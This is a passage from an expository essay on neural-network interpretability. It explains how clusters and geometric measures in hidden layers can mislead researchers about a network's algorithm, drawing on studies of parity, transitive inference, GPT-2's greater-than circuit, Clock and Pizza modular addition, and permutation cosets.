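If all sixteen strings are equally likely, the counts 0 to 4 have probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The entropy of the count is therefore 2.03 bits, while the entropy of parity is 1 bit. The table compares idealised networks that differ in what their hidden layers separate.

| What the hidden layer separates | Clusters | Bits shared with parity | Bits shared with the count | Bits in the clusters beyond the count |
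| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd and even | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity of the first two bits and of the last two | 4 | 1 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| Number of ones | 5 | 1 | 2.03 | 0 |
| Every string | 16 | 1 | 2.03 | 1.97 |

All four networks score the full 1 bit on parity, so the parity partition can't distinguish them. The count partition separates the counting network from the one that tracks odd and even. Only the last column separates counting from memorising, because a layer that keeps every string apart also contains the count.

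A linear parity probe would not help identify the network's strategy. The output unit in Rumelhart and colleagues' network applies a linear threshold to the hidden layer, so parity must be linearly readable from that layer in any network of this design that computes parity correctly.

K-means with two clusters would hide parity here, as with the reversal counts of the six arrangements. Its best split separates the strings with at most one 1 from all the others, and separating the strings with at least three 1s from the rest is equally good. Either split has only 0.12 bits of mutual information with parity.

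### A checksum in twelve-bit parity

Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma (1999), in *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance*, found a form of counting that a test for the plain count would miss. They trained networks with 20 hidden units on 1,000 of the 4,096 possible 12-bit strings and tested them on strings outside the training set. Nine of the ten networks had error rates of about 1%, and the tenth performed at chance.

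The training method is unusual because a grid of 49 prototypes learns alongside the network. Each prototype comes to represent a group of similar hidden codes and takes the label odd or even from the strings in that group. The training rule then pulls each hidden code towards the nearest prototype with the correct label. After training, every prototype that had any strings had strings of only one parity.

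Weijters and colleagues listed the strings belonging to one prototype and at first saw nothing in common except parity. They found the explanation in the weights from each input to the hidden units, which were all negative for inputs 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 and all positive for inputs 4, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 12. The strings in a cluster all had the same checksum, which is the number of ones at positive inputs minus the number at negative inputs. For example, the string with ones only at inputs 1 and 2 and the string with ones only at inputs 3, 7, 9 and 10 both have a checksum of −2, and they were in the same cluster despite having different numbers of ones.

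The checksum is odd exactly when the number of ones is odd, because changing a plus to a minus changes the total by an even amount. It is also equivalent to a count, because if we flip the six bits at the negative inputs, the number of ones in the new string is the checksum plus 6. Rumelhart and colleagues' network counted zeros, which is the same as flipping every bit and counting ones. A network can flip any subset of the bits and still compute parity by counting, so a single counting strategy corresponds to many different partitions.

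With all twelve-bit strings equally likely, the checksum and the plain count each have an entropy of 2.84 bits, but their mutual information is only 1.01 bits. A network that tracked only whether the count was odd or even would share exactly 1 bit with the plain count. A researcher who tested only the plain count would therefore probably conclude that the checksum network tracked odd and even. The number of clusters would be a reason to doubt that conclusion, and the signs of the weights showed that the network computed the checksum.

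The training rule partly explains the clustering, since it is designed to push codes together. When Weijters and colleagues fitted the same kind of grid to networks trained in the ordinary way, the groups were much less orderly, and those networks also generalised worse. The tightness of the clusters is therefore weak evidence of how networks usually solve parity. But the rule uses only the labels odd and even, not checksums, so the contents of the clusters are still evidence of how this network solved it. A network trained the same way also learned to name the day of the week for a date, but Weijters and colleagues found no comparably simple account of its clusters.

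### Odd digits and large digits

With bit strings, the count determines the parity. A network can also be trained to classify parity and magnitude as separate properties. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8. The network had to classify each digit as odd or even and as small (1 to 4) or large (5 to 8).

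There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A linear classifier could read nearly all of these divisions, including many that mean nothing, almost perfectly from the last hidden layer. Bernardi and colleagues therefore used two stricter measures.

The first is cross-condition generalisation. To test parity, a researcher might train a linear classifier to separate 1, 3 and 5 from 2, 4 and 6, then test it on 7 and 8. The score is the average accuracy over all choices of held-out digits. An ordinary probe is trained on every digit, so it can succeed by learning which side each one belongs on. When digits are held out, the classifier succeeds only if the difference between odd and even is much the same for them as for the training digits.

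The second, the parallelism score, measures that sameness directly. Each odd digit is paired with an even one, and an arrow of length 1 points from the average code of one towards the average code of the other. If v₁ to v₄ are the four arrows, then

parallelism score = the maximum, over all 24 pairings, of (1/6) Σ vᵢ·vⱼ,

where the sum runs over the six pairs of different arrows. The score is 1 if some pairing makes all four arrows parallel. It is small if the codes are in random positions in a space with many dimensions.

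Only parity and magnitude scored significantly above chance on cross-condition generalisation, and they also had the two highest parallelism scores. The digits seem to be arranged roughly as a rectangle in this layer, with parity along one side and magnitude along the other. The rectangle isn't perfect, because a linear classifier could separate small odd and large even digits from the rest, which would be impossible if the rectangle were flat.

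This is not evidence of an ordering strategy, because training required the network to report large or small, and the measurement came from the last layer before that report. Bernardi and colleagues designed the simulation to check whether their measures would pick out the two trained variables, and the measures did. The magnitude axis also only divides the numbers into two halves. A number line would place 4 closer to 5 than to 1, but nothing in the task requires that, and the measures for balanced halves don't test it.

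The parallelism score can be misleading even when a code is ordered. Suppose a layer places the digits 1 to 8 at equal steps along a straight line. Pairing 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and 7 with 8 gives four arrows that all point the same way, so parity gets a perfect score of 1. Yet no threshold on the line separates odd from even. Fourteen of the 35 divisions would get a perfect score. Bernardi and colleagues warn that a high parallelism score doesn't guarantee cross-condition generalisation, and both measures are needed for a number line.

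Most of the paper is about recordings from 1,378 neurons in two monkeys, which had to keep track of which of two rule sets was in force without being given a cue. Measuring clustering alone would have shown an abstract representation of the current rule set only in the hippocampus. The stricter measures also showed one in two areas of prefrontal cortex, where the codes differed in a consistent direction without clustering. Cross-condition generalisation for the rule set was lower when the monkeys made mistakes, but ordinary decoding accuracy did not differ significantly. This is a correlation between geometry and behaviour, which can't be obtained from the digit network.

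### Learning an order from neighbouring pairs

In transitive inference, a network learns only that A beats B, B beats C and so on, and must then choose correctly between items it has never seen together, such as B and E. The items are arbitrary, so any order in the hidden codes must come from training.

In *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024) used seven items, each represented by 100 random numbers. They began with feedforward models that received both items at once. All 100 logistic regressions and all 100 multi-layer networks generalised to every new pair. These models turned each item's rank into a magnitude and its position, left or right, into a sign, then added the two items' signed values.

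A model can order pairs it wasn't trained on by giving each item a single score and picking the item with the higher score. If it gets every neighbouring pair right this way, it must also get every other pair right, because numerical order is transitive. Training adjusts the scores until the training pairs come out right, without the model ever combining "B beats C" with "C beats D" to conclude that B beats D.

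The even spacing of a number line can arise just as easily. Suppose every trained pair must differ by at least 1 and training favours small scores, as L2 regularisation (a penalty on the squares of a model's parameters) does. The scores with the smallest sum of squares are then 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. B and F end up 4 apart even though they were never compared in training. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) makes a similar argument for transformers, assuming that the network reads the comparison linearly from the items' codes. It concludes that L2 regularisation must favour a one-dimensional arrangement in order of rank. The spacing in its transformers deviated from even spacing in a regular way, which the paper matches to an effect known from human and animal studies.

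Hidden codes that lie along a line in rank order are decent evidence that a network compares scores, but poor evidence that it worked out the order by any kind of reasoning.

The usual pattern of errors and response times in this task also suggests a strategy based on order. People and animals do better on items that are far apart in the order, and so did all of Kay and colleagues' successful recurrent networks. A procedure that chained neighbouring pairs together would need more steps for distant items, so we would expect it to do worse on them. But *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports that both people and networks can generalise in either of two ways, by reading a new relation directly from the geometry of the codes or by deriving it from learned relations. It classes the studies by Bernardi and colleagues and by Kay and colleagues as examples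 of the geometric view, along with *Neural knowledge assembly in humans and neural networks* by Nelli and colleagues (2023).

### Half a turn between two items

In their main experiment, Kay and colleagues presented the two items one after the other with a delay between them, so the network had to remember the first. They trained recurrent networks of 100 units on only the neighbouring pairs. In some networks, training could change both the input weights and the recurrent weights, while in others the input weights stayed random. They also varied the initial connection strength and how strongly training penalised large weights and high activity.

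In networks with trainable inputs and strong penalties, the codes for the first item lay along a line in order of rank. During the delay, the activity rotated by about half a turn, reversing the order along the line. The second item then pushed the activity along the same axis.

With the scores above, showing B first sets the activity to 2, and the half turn changes it to −2. Showing E second adds its score of −1, which brings the total to −3, and a negative total means the network chooses the first item. In the other order, E sets the activity to −1, the half turn changes it to +1, and B adds 2. The total is +3, so the network chooses the second item. The network in effect subtracts one item's rank from the other's, and larger differences in rank give totals further from zero.

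Kay and colleagues provide much stronger evidence for an ordering procedure than a picture of ranked codes would. They identified the rotation from the network's dynamics, then simulated only the two-dimensional plane in which it takes place. Given the two items in sequence, this reduced system still separated trials in which the first item was correct from those in which the second was. They also showed that the axis of subtraction lined up with the direction that separated the network's two choices.

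Other networks had random, fixed input weights, so the items' codes couldn't be in order when they first arrived. In the most strongly constrained of these networks, the codes lined up only later, through the recurrent dynamics. In the least constrained ones, Kay and colleagues' measure of collinearity stayed below 0.5 even late on, yet the networks they analysed answered every pair correctly, so transitive inference doesn't require a clear line either.

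Every network answered all the training pairs correctly, but many failed on new pairs, so training accuracy did not show which networks had found a general solution.

| Constraints in training | Networks that generalised fully, out of 200: inputs trainable | Inputs fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | 200 | 200 |
| High | 200 | 181 |
| Intermediate | 198 | 165 |
| Low | 192 | 110 |
| Lowest | 162 | 65 |

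The solutions also produced different patterns of response times. The subtracting networks were faster when an item from either end of the order, A or G, came second, while networks with fixed inputs were almost always faster when it came first. In a large experiment, Kay and colleagues found that people's behaviour was inconsistent with a class of networks that characteristically used what the paper calls an intuitive solution, presumably the subtractive one. Response times can therefore help rule out a strategy when nobody can inspect the codes.

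### Joining two lists

Fixed scores are not enough when a single new fact changes the order. In *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, recurrent networks whose connections keep changing during the task learned the order ABCD, then the order EFGH, and then that D beats E. Afterward, they could put items from both lists in order.

Suppose each list starts with the scores 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the new fact changes only the scores of D and E, the smallest change that puts D one point ahead moves D up to 0.5 and E down to −0.5. D is then level with B and above C, which contradicts the first list, and C is still below F when it should be above it. The correct solution moves the whole second list down by 4, including F, G and H, even though they did not appear in the new trial.

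A researcher would see items arranged in order both before and after the change, and might describe both arrangements as number lines, but the second came about differently. A network that succeeds at joining lists must have some way to apply a new fact to items that are absent, and the final codes alone would not show how it does this.

### Later years in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a comparison task that the language model GPT-2 Small was not specifically trained on. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a two-digit year later than 11. They found neurons that together make earlier years less likely and later years more likely, with the cutoff depending on the starting year.

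In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability research company Goodfire studied the same task with a different tool. It trained a replacement for the model's feedforward layers that represents their computation using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers picked out the features that contributed most to the answer for the 1711 sentence, then varied the starting year and measured how much each feature promoted or suppressed each possible answer.

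Many of the influential features promoted larger numbers, but few looked like a comparison between two points on a scale. One strongly promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted answers from just above 10 to about 30. A third responded only to 11. Goodfire remarks that such narrow features look more like special-case lookups than the original study's neurons do.

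A lookup table that lists all the later years for each starting year would give the same ordered pattern of answers as subtraction. When the pattern appears only in the sum of many features, its order is therefore partly just what the task requires. A common scale would be better supported if the same features worked across a wide range of starting years, but some of the most influential features did not work across such a range.

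Goodfire also found a parity feature in the same sentence. For odd starting years, it promoted even answers and suppressed odd ones. It ranked sixth of 146 features in its contribution to the answer 20. The task does not require an even answer, since 12 and 13 are equally good continuations of 1711. In ordinary text, the feature was most active just before the second half of a contrast, such as at the "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one instance. Another feature was active mainly for starting years ending in 1 and promoted answers ending in 2, which looks more like counting up by one.

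A researcher might well find that the codes for this sentence group by parity, and might also find that they group by size. Neither finding would establish how the model picks a later year. The parity feature contributes to particular answers but does not help make them later than 11, so a feature can affect the output without being part of the procedure for the task.

These features are provisional. Goodfire selected them using a single sentence, and the replacement model reached a token accuracy of only 59%. For several features, the measured effect on the answers did not match the text that activated them most, perhaps because the effect of each feature was measured separately. The original study established its circuit by intervening on the model, but Goodfire did not repeat those interventions when analyzing the features.

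## Why do rival explanations fit the same geometry in networks that learn arithmetic?

In modular addition, we divide the ordinary sum of two numbers by a fixed number, the modulus, and keep the remainder. With modulus 12, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. This is how hours add on a clock face, where 12 and 1 are neighbours even though they are far apart on a number line.

Small networks can learn this task perfectly, and several teams have analyzed how they do it. The teams mostly agree on the geometry, in which the numbers lie on circles. They disagree about how the networks compute the answer from the circles, and about whether their different accounts describe different algorithms.

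### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small transformers and found that they turn addition into rotation about a circle. The network gives each number a the code

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p,

where p is the modulus and k, the frequency, is a whole number. With k = 1, the numbers go round in their usual order. Other frequencies change the order. With modulus 59 and frequency 17, the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52, because seven steps of 17/59 of a turn come to just over two full turns. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

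A circle suits modular addition because adding 3 rotates every number by the same angle, including those that wrap round. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also reviews a proof that, in a simplified network with one hidden layer, waves of this kind give the correct answer the largest possible margin over the other answers.

These networks memorise their training sums first and get new sums right only much later, a pattern called grokking. Accuracy on new sums jumps suddenly, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the circular mechanism grows gradually while accuracy is still poor. As with the recurrent parity networks, the answers alone don't show when the internal procedure changed.

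### 10 + 3 by two routes

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza, which starts from the same circles. Both end by scoring every candidate answer, and the network picks the answer with the highest score.

Take 10 + 3 with modulus 12 and frequency 1. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, so their codes are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The Clock adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

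cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.87
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.5.

The result is the point at 30°, which is the code for 1.

The Pizza instead averages the two codes, which gives (0.25, 0.067). This point is inside the circle, on a line through the centre at 15°. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 1, such as 0 and 1 or 6 and 7, is on the same line. To find the answer, the network has to double the line's angle, and it can do this approximately with absolute values because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Here, the first new coordinate is 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.095 for the second. The new point is at about 27°, and the nearest number is 1.

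The Clock needs multiplication, which a transformer can do with its attention. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute together. The scores for a candidate c also differ:

Clock score = cos w(a + b − c)
Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, so a Pizza network should be much more confident about the first sum, although both equal 1. If the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, the factor is 0. The midpoints of 10 and 4 and of 9 and 3 are both at the centre, so the network can't use this circle to distinguish their sums, which are 2 and 0. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is still small for nearly opposite pairs. Extra circles help because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't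 be opposite on another.

So the circles are not evidence for either algorithm. The algorithms differ at the next step, where the Clock gives 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 the same code and the Pizza gives them different codes.

### Two measures and an attention dial

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell apart the algorithms of two one-layer transformers trained with modulus 59. One transformer had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which weights both numbers equally whatever their values.

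Gradient symmetricity asks whether small changes to the two numbers' codes affect a score in the same way. If Q(a,b,c) is the score for candidate c, then

gradient symmetricity = the average cosine similarity between ∂Q/∂E(a) and ∂Q/∂E(b),

where each gradient lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate of a code. A Pizza network uses only the sum of the two codes, so the gradients are identical and the measure is 1. For an ideal Clock, the similarity works out as cos w(a − b), which averages 0 over all pairs. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the one with ordinary attention. The second network was clearly not a Pizza, but 0.33 is also some way from an ideal Clock.

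Distance irrelevance asks how little the score of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b:

distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation among pairs with the same difference) / (standard deviation among all pairs).

Distance irrelevance is 0 if the difference between the two inputs completely determines the score and close to 1 if the difference has no effect. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding sign of a Pizza, and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock.

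The best evidence in *The Clock and the Pizza* for the Pizza algorithm comes from the constant-attention network with all but one circle removed from its codes. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Accuracy fell to 32.8% and was zero at particular differences between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. In the other network, accuracy with isolated circles didn't depend on the difference.

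Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the trained networks changed fairly sharply from Pizzas to Clocks. Wider networks needed a larger share to change, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. After several tries, however, the researchers trained a very wide network with fully ordinary attention that was a Pizza by both measures. Some networks may use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

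This map covers only networks with clean circles. These made up 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others had representations that lay along lines or looping curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later work. Some of the loops may be ordinary circles plotted on poorly chosen axes, since plotting waves of different frequencies against each other also produces looping curves.

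### Remainders and near-remainders

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, argues that Clocks and Pizzas carry out the same abstract algorithm. The idea comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be determined from its remainders when divided by small numbers.

With modulus 12, a circle of frequency 4 has only three positions. The numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 share one position, so a number's position gives its remainder after division by 3. A circle of frequency 3 gives the remainder after division by 4. For 10 + 3, the remainders after division by 3 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The remainders after division by 4 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, leaving 1 after division by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 that has remainder 1 in both cases is 1.

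Numbers that share a position form a coset, and here each coset is an exact cluster. But 59 is prime, so each of the 59 numbers has its own position on every circle. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of neighbours on one of the circles. At frequency 17, such a run might be 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14. A neuron that responds most to 0 also responds strongly to the other four. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the correct answer is the one consistent with all the frequencies.

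They also calculate how many frequencies this takes. If a network picks m frequencies at random and adds up their waves, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for modulus 59 and eight for modulus 5,900. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether the modulus was prime or not. Networks trained with modulus 66 also favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, which fits the idea that they use remainders where they can. An exception was the network with one hidden layer and no trainable codes for the numbers, which learned about n/2 frequencies.

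The weakness of this account is how little it rules out. An approximate coset can be a run of any length, and the proof itself notes that every wave-shaped neuron satisfies the theorem. Once we know that the neurons compute waves, we learn nothing more from hearing that they respond to approximate cosets. The real evidence is in the frequency counts and in tests that replaced neurons with fitted waves, which left accuracy at 100% in many different networks. (In transformers with more than one layer, the later layers also needed waves in a + b, not only separate waves in a and b.)

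### A disc inside the Clock networks

That paper's five authors also contributed to a more specific challenge, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the supposed Clock networks don't compute an angle sum in their first hidden layer.

They start from the observation that a first-layer neuron's input, before the ReLU, is close to

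cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are constants for that neuron. If φ = ψ in every neuron of one frequency, those neurons together depend only on the sum of the two codes. The possible sums fill a disc, which is the Pizza geometry. If φ and ψ are independent, the neurons need both codes separately, and the pairs of numbers form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case leaves room for the Clock, but the starting formula already excludes it, because cos w(a + b) is not a wave in a plus a wave in b. The argument therefore depends on how well the formula fits real networks.

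| What the layer computes from the two codes (modulus 59, one circle) | Distinct results for the 3,481 ordered pairs | Pairs that share a result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angle sum (Clock) | 59 | all pairs with the same answer |
| Vector sum (Pizza, a disc) | 1,770 | the same two numbers in either order |
| Both codes side by side (torus) | 3,481 | none |

All three codes share the maximum of 5.88 bits with the answer, so only the pairs they merge can tell them apart.

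The strongest evidence against the Clock comes from a network that Zhong and colleagues released as an example of one. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped its first-layer neurons by frequency. In the group they plotted, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the pairs of numbers formed a disc almost identical to that of a released Pizza network. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. With both kinds of attention, the two numbers in that pair tended to be close together on the circle, as they should be if φ = ψ. By one measure, the distributions of these pairs differed by 0.034 between the two kinds of attention, and by 0.17 or more between either kind and a network that receives the codes side by side, the design that had the torus.

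The evidence on Zhong and colleagues' side comes partly from the same paper. On gradient symmetricity, the gap between constant and ordinary attention was 0.775, which the paper's own table calls a very strong difference, although its text concludes that the two designs are very close on every measure. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also contained a Clock-like wave in a + b on top of the usual formula. (The two designs had different learning rates and weight penalties, so part of the gap may come from training.)

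It seems likely that the first layer of these networks is mostly a Pizza and that ordinary attention adds a weak Clock component. The gradient symmetricity of 0.33, well above the ideal Clock's 0, also fits this. If this is right, it would be an exaggeration to say that these networks use either two separate algorithms or a single identical one.

### Cosets of three letters

The argument over how networks multiply permutations is similar, but the clusters are easier to see. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. This is one step of the tracking task that transformers performed on long lists.

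Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks using group representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the rearrangements. For three letters, each rearrangement corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a triangle, which has its own 2 × 2 matrix. Parity is a simpler representation that assigns +1 to even rearrangements and −1 to odd ones. The Clock applies the same idea to numbers, using rotation matrices. Chughtai and colleagues reported that networks consistently learned this algorithm, but that the choice of representations and the order in which a network learned them were arbitrary.

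Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same networks for five and six objects and concluded instead that the networks used cosets.

A subgroup is a set of rearrangements in which doing any two in turn gives a member of the set. For example, ABC (no change) and BAC (swap the first two) form a subgroup of the three-letter group. Combining each of them with the same other rearrangement gives a coset. The order of combination determines whether it is a left or right coset, and *An introduction to the symmetric group algebra* (2025) lists both kinds for a subgroup of this type.

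| Subgroup | Cosets | What the members share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABC, BAC | ABC, BAC / ACB, BCA / CAB, CBA | the place of C |
| ABC, BAC | ABC, BAC / ACB, CAB / BCA, CBA | the letter in third place |
| ABC, BCA, CAB | ABC, BCA, CAB / ACB, BAC, CBA | parity |

Each row of cosets is a partition of the six arrangements. As in the tracking task, parity is easy to combine, and every network Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons for it. The place of one object alone isn't enough, so the networks combined two partitions.

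In one example with five objects, the first rearrangement moves the object in place 5 to some place i, and the second moves the object in some place j to place 1. The combined rearrangement moves the object from place 5 to place 1 only if i = j. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers, one for i (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places 1 to 5) and one for j (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4), so the total is 0 exactly when i and j match. The ReLU turns negative totals into 0 as well, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects those. If both neurons output 0, the object has gone from place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such checks for five objects, and their results identify the full rearrangement.

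Stander and colleagues noticed the pattern when they plotted the inputs to a single neuron and saw only a few distinct values. To measure it, they took the ratio of the variance of these inputs within each coset to the variance over all rearrangements. A ratio near 0 means that the neuron's inputs are nearly the same for all members of a coset. Almost every neuron fitted the cosets of some subgroup. Clustering the whole layer could easily have missed this, because the 25 answers together distinguish all 120 rearrangements.

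### Vectors that connect the two accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts left out part of the structure. The networks had learned a small set of vectors that each of the representation's matrices permutes.

The arrows from the centre of the triangle to its three corners form such a set, because any rotation or reflection of the triangle takes each corner to a corner. Suppose a neuron applies the matrix of a rearrangement to one of these arrows and measures how far the result points in some fixed direction. There are only three possible results, one for each coset. If the neuron started from an arbitrary arrow, there could be six, and they would not group by coset. For five objects, the main example is a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

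The networks therefore did contain both the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues saw and the cosets. Wu and colleagues' account predicts that neurons will merge the members of a coset, which doesn't follow from a representation alone. It also predicts which number each coset should receive, which a list of cosets doesn't determine.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only weaken it.

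The program builds an idealised network from the explanation. For each pair of rearrangements, it calculates how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the others in the idealised network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If those differences are too small to overturn the lead, the real network must be right on that pair.

A guarantee of at least 0% accuracy is always valid but useless. Running the network on every pair gives the exact accuracy, but this takes 14,400 runs for five objects and requires no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should therefore give a high guarantee in less time than checking every pair. Wu and colleagues' explanation was three times as fast as checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five objects. They couldn't obtain a useful guarantee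 from either earlier explanation alone.

This is better evidence than a picture of the codes that happens to match a theory, because the proof has to account for the network's actual weights. The comparison still isn't neutral, because Wu and colleagues wrote the proofs for their rivals' explanations as well as their own, and someone else might find a better proof. A low guarantee for the other 55% of networks could mean that they work differently, or only that their weights were too noisy for the proof.

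### When two descriptions are two algorithms

Two descriptions represent different algorithms if they require different intermediate quantities at the same stage, as the Clock and the Pizza do. A network can contain some of each algorithm, but the two descriptions can't both fully describe the same stage.

Two descriptions are of the same algorithm at different levels of detail when the quantities in one can be calculated from those in the other. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of links that programmers can write with different data structures. Their approximate cosets describe both the Clock and the Pizza in less detail. Finding approximate cosets in every network therefore can't show that Clocks are Pizzas, just as two programs that both use breadth-first search may store their data differently. The disc in the released Clock network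 can show that Clocks are Pizzas, because it is inconsistent with what a Clock should compute at that layer.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count the disc and the torus as one solution, because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. But the projection discards the order of the two numbers, which the torus network still encodes at that layer. The two networks therefore have different intermediate quantities, even if every later step serves the same purpose. Whether to call them one algorithm depends on whether the order matters to the question. It doesn't matter for predicting the answer to a sum, but it would for predicting the effect of altering the encoding of only one number.

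## When do clusters mislead about the algorithm?

Researchers could tell the Clock from the Pizza by examining the step after the circles. In most networks, the step after the clustered representations is much harder to interpret, so a mistake based on the clusters may go uncorrected. Kolen objected that the observer's choice of regions creates the states, but clusters can also mislead when the regions are sensible.

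### Joint and separate shape detectors

Morrison and colleagues also trained image classifiers. Unlike the two algorithms for 2x + 2, the candidate algorithms for this task can merge different inputs. Each image showed a square, circle, ellipse or capsule. The correct label depended on which of two groups the shape belonged to, and on the object's shade, its size and the shade of the background. A network could have one joint detector for both shapes in a group, say squares and circles, or a separate detector for each. A network with a joint detector doesn't need to distinguish squares from circles, so we would expect their codes to move closer together.

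Morrison and colleagues again retrained the networks to find out which kind of detectors each had. One new set of labels grouped the shapes differently, while the others kept the groups but reversed the effect of another property, such as the background. A network with joint detectors should be slow to learn the new grouping, because it has to separate shapes it used to treat alike. By this test, 29 of 60 networks had joint detectors and 24 had separate ones. Yet a decoder identified the individual shapes about equally well in both types, and the patterns of distances among codes were no more alike within a type than between types. In an experiment with pictures of three-dimensional objects, 20 networks had joint detectors and 36 had separate ones, again with no visible difference in geometry. *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm* (Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters,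 2025) reports a similar result for networks that classify ellipses.

The decoding result is less damaging to clustering than it might seem. A decoder may be able to tell squares from circles even in a network whose later layers treat them alike. Both types of network would then show all four shapes, so clusters would be uninformative but wouldn't favour the wrong answer. The labels "joint" and "separate" may also be wrong, leaving no difference for clustering to find.

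### Is learning speed a fair standard?

That possibility depends on how far we can trust learning speed. For 2x + 2, Morrison and colleagues used six pairs of new rules, from 4x + 2 and 4x + 4 up to 20x + 2 and 20x + 20. They labelled a network only if the same algorithm correctly predicted which rule the network would learn faster in at least five of the six pairs. If each pair were a coin flip, about 22% of the networks would have received a label, but 67% did. So learning speed reflects some stable property of each network.

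It is less clear that the property is the order of the steps. The six pairs are nearly the same test with a different multiplier, so they would tend to agree whatever made one rule easier than the other. Morrison and colleagues also added two more pairs and repeated the classification for every choice of six pairs out of the eight. The average agreement was about 0.85, but any two choices share at least four pairs, so this check has a similar weakness.

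The best argument against the test comes from the same paper. Morrison and colleagues built a tiny network by hand that doubles its input and then adds 2. With ordinary gradient descent, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, which is the right result for doubling first. When they changed the learning rule to also penalise differences between the weights, the same network learned 4x + 4 faster, and the test classified it as adding first, even though the way it computed 2x + 2 had not changed. The penalty presumably helps with 4x + 4 because the multiplier and the added number are equal.

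Morrison and colleagues present this as a dilemma. If a network's internal parts determine its algorithm, current methods give us no reason to trust the test on the 100 trained networks, although better measures of similarity might later justify trusting it. If learning speed itself determines the algorithm, a network's algorithm depends on how someone would train it next. This is hard to accept if an algorithm is a sequence of intermediate quantities, because future training can't affect how a network computes its present answers.

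Learning speed could be good evidence of which algorithm a network uses, even if it doesn't define the algorithm. Under a fixed learning rule, it depends on how the computation is divided among the weights, which may differ between two networks with the same outputs. To measure how good the evidence is, someone could train networks with a unit forced to equal x + 1 or 2x, so that the steps are known, and count how often the test identifies them correctly. Without this calibration, these experiments can't establish that clustering missed a real difference between algorithms.

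### An elephant in the hidden layer

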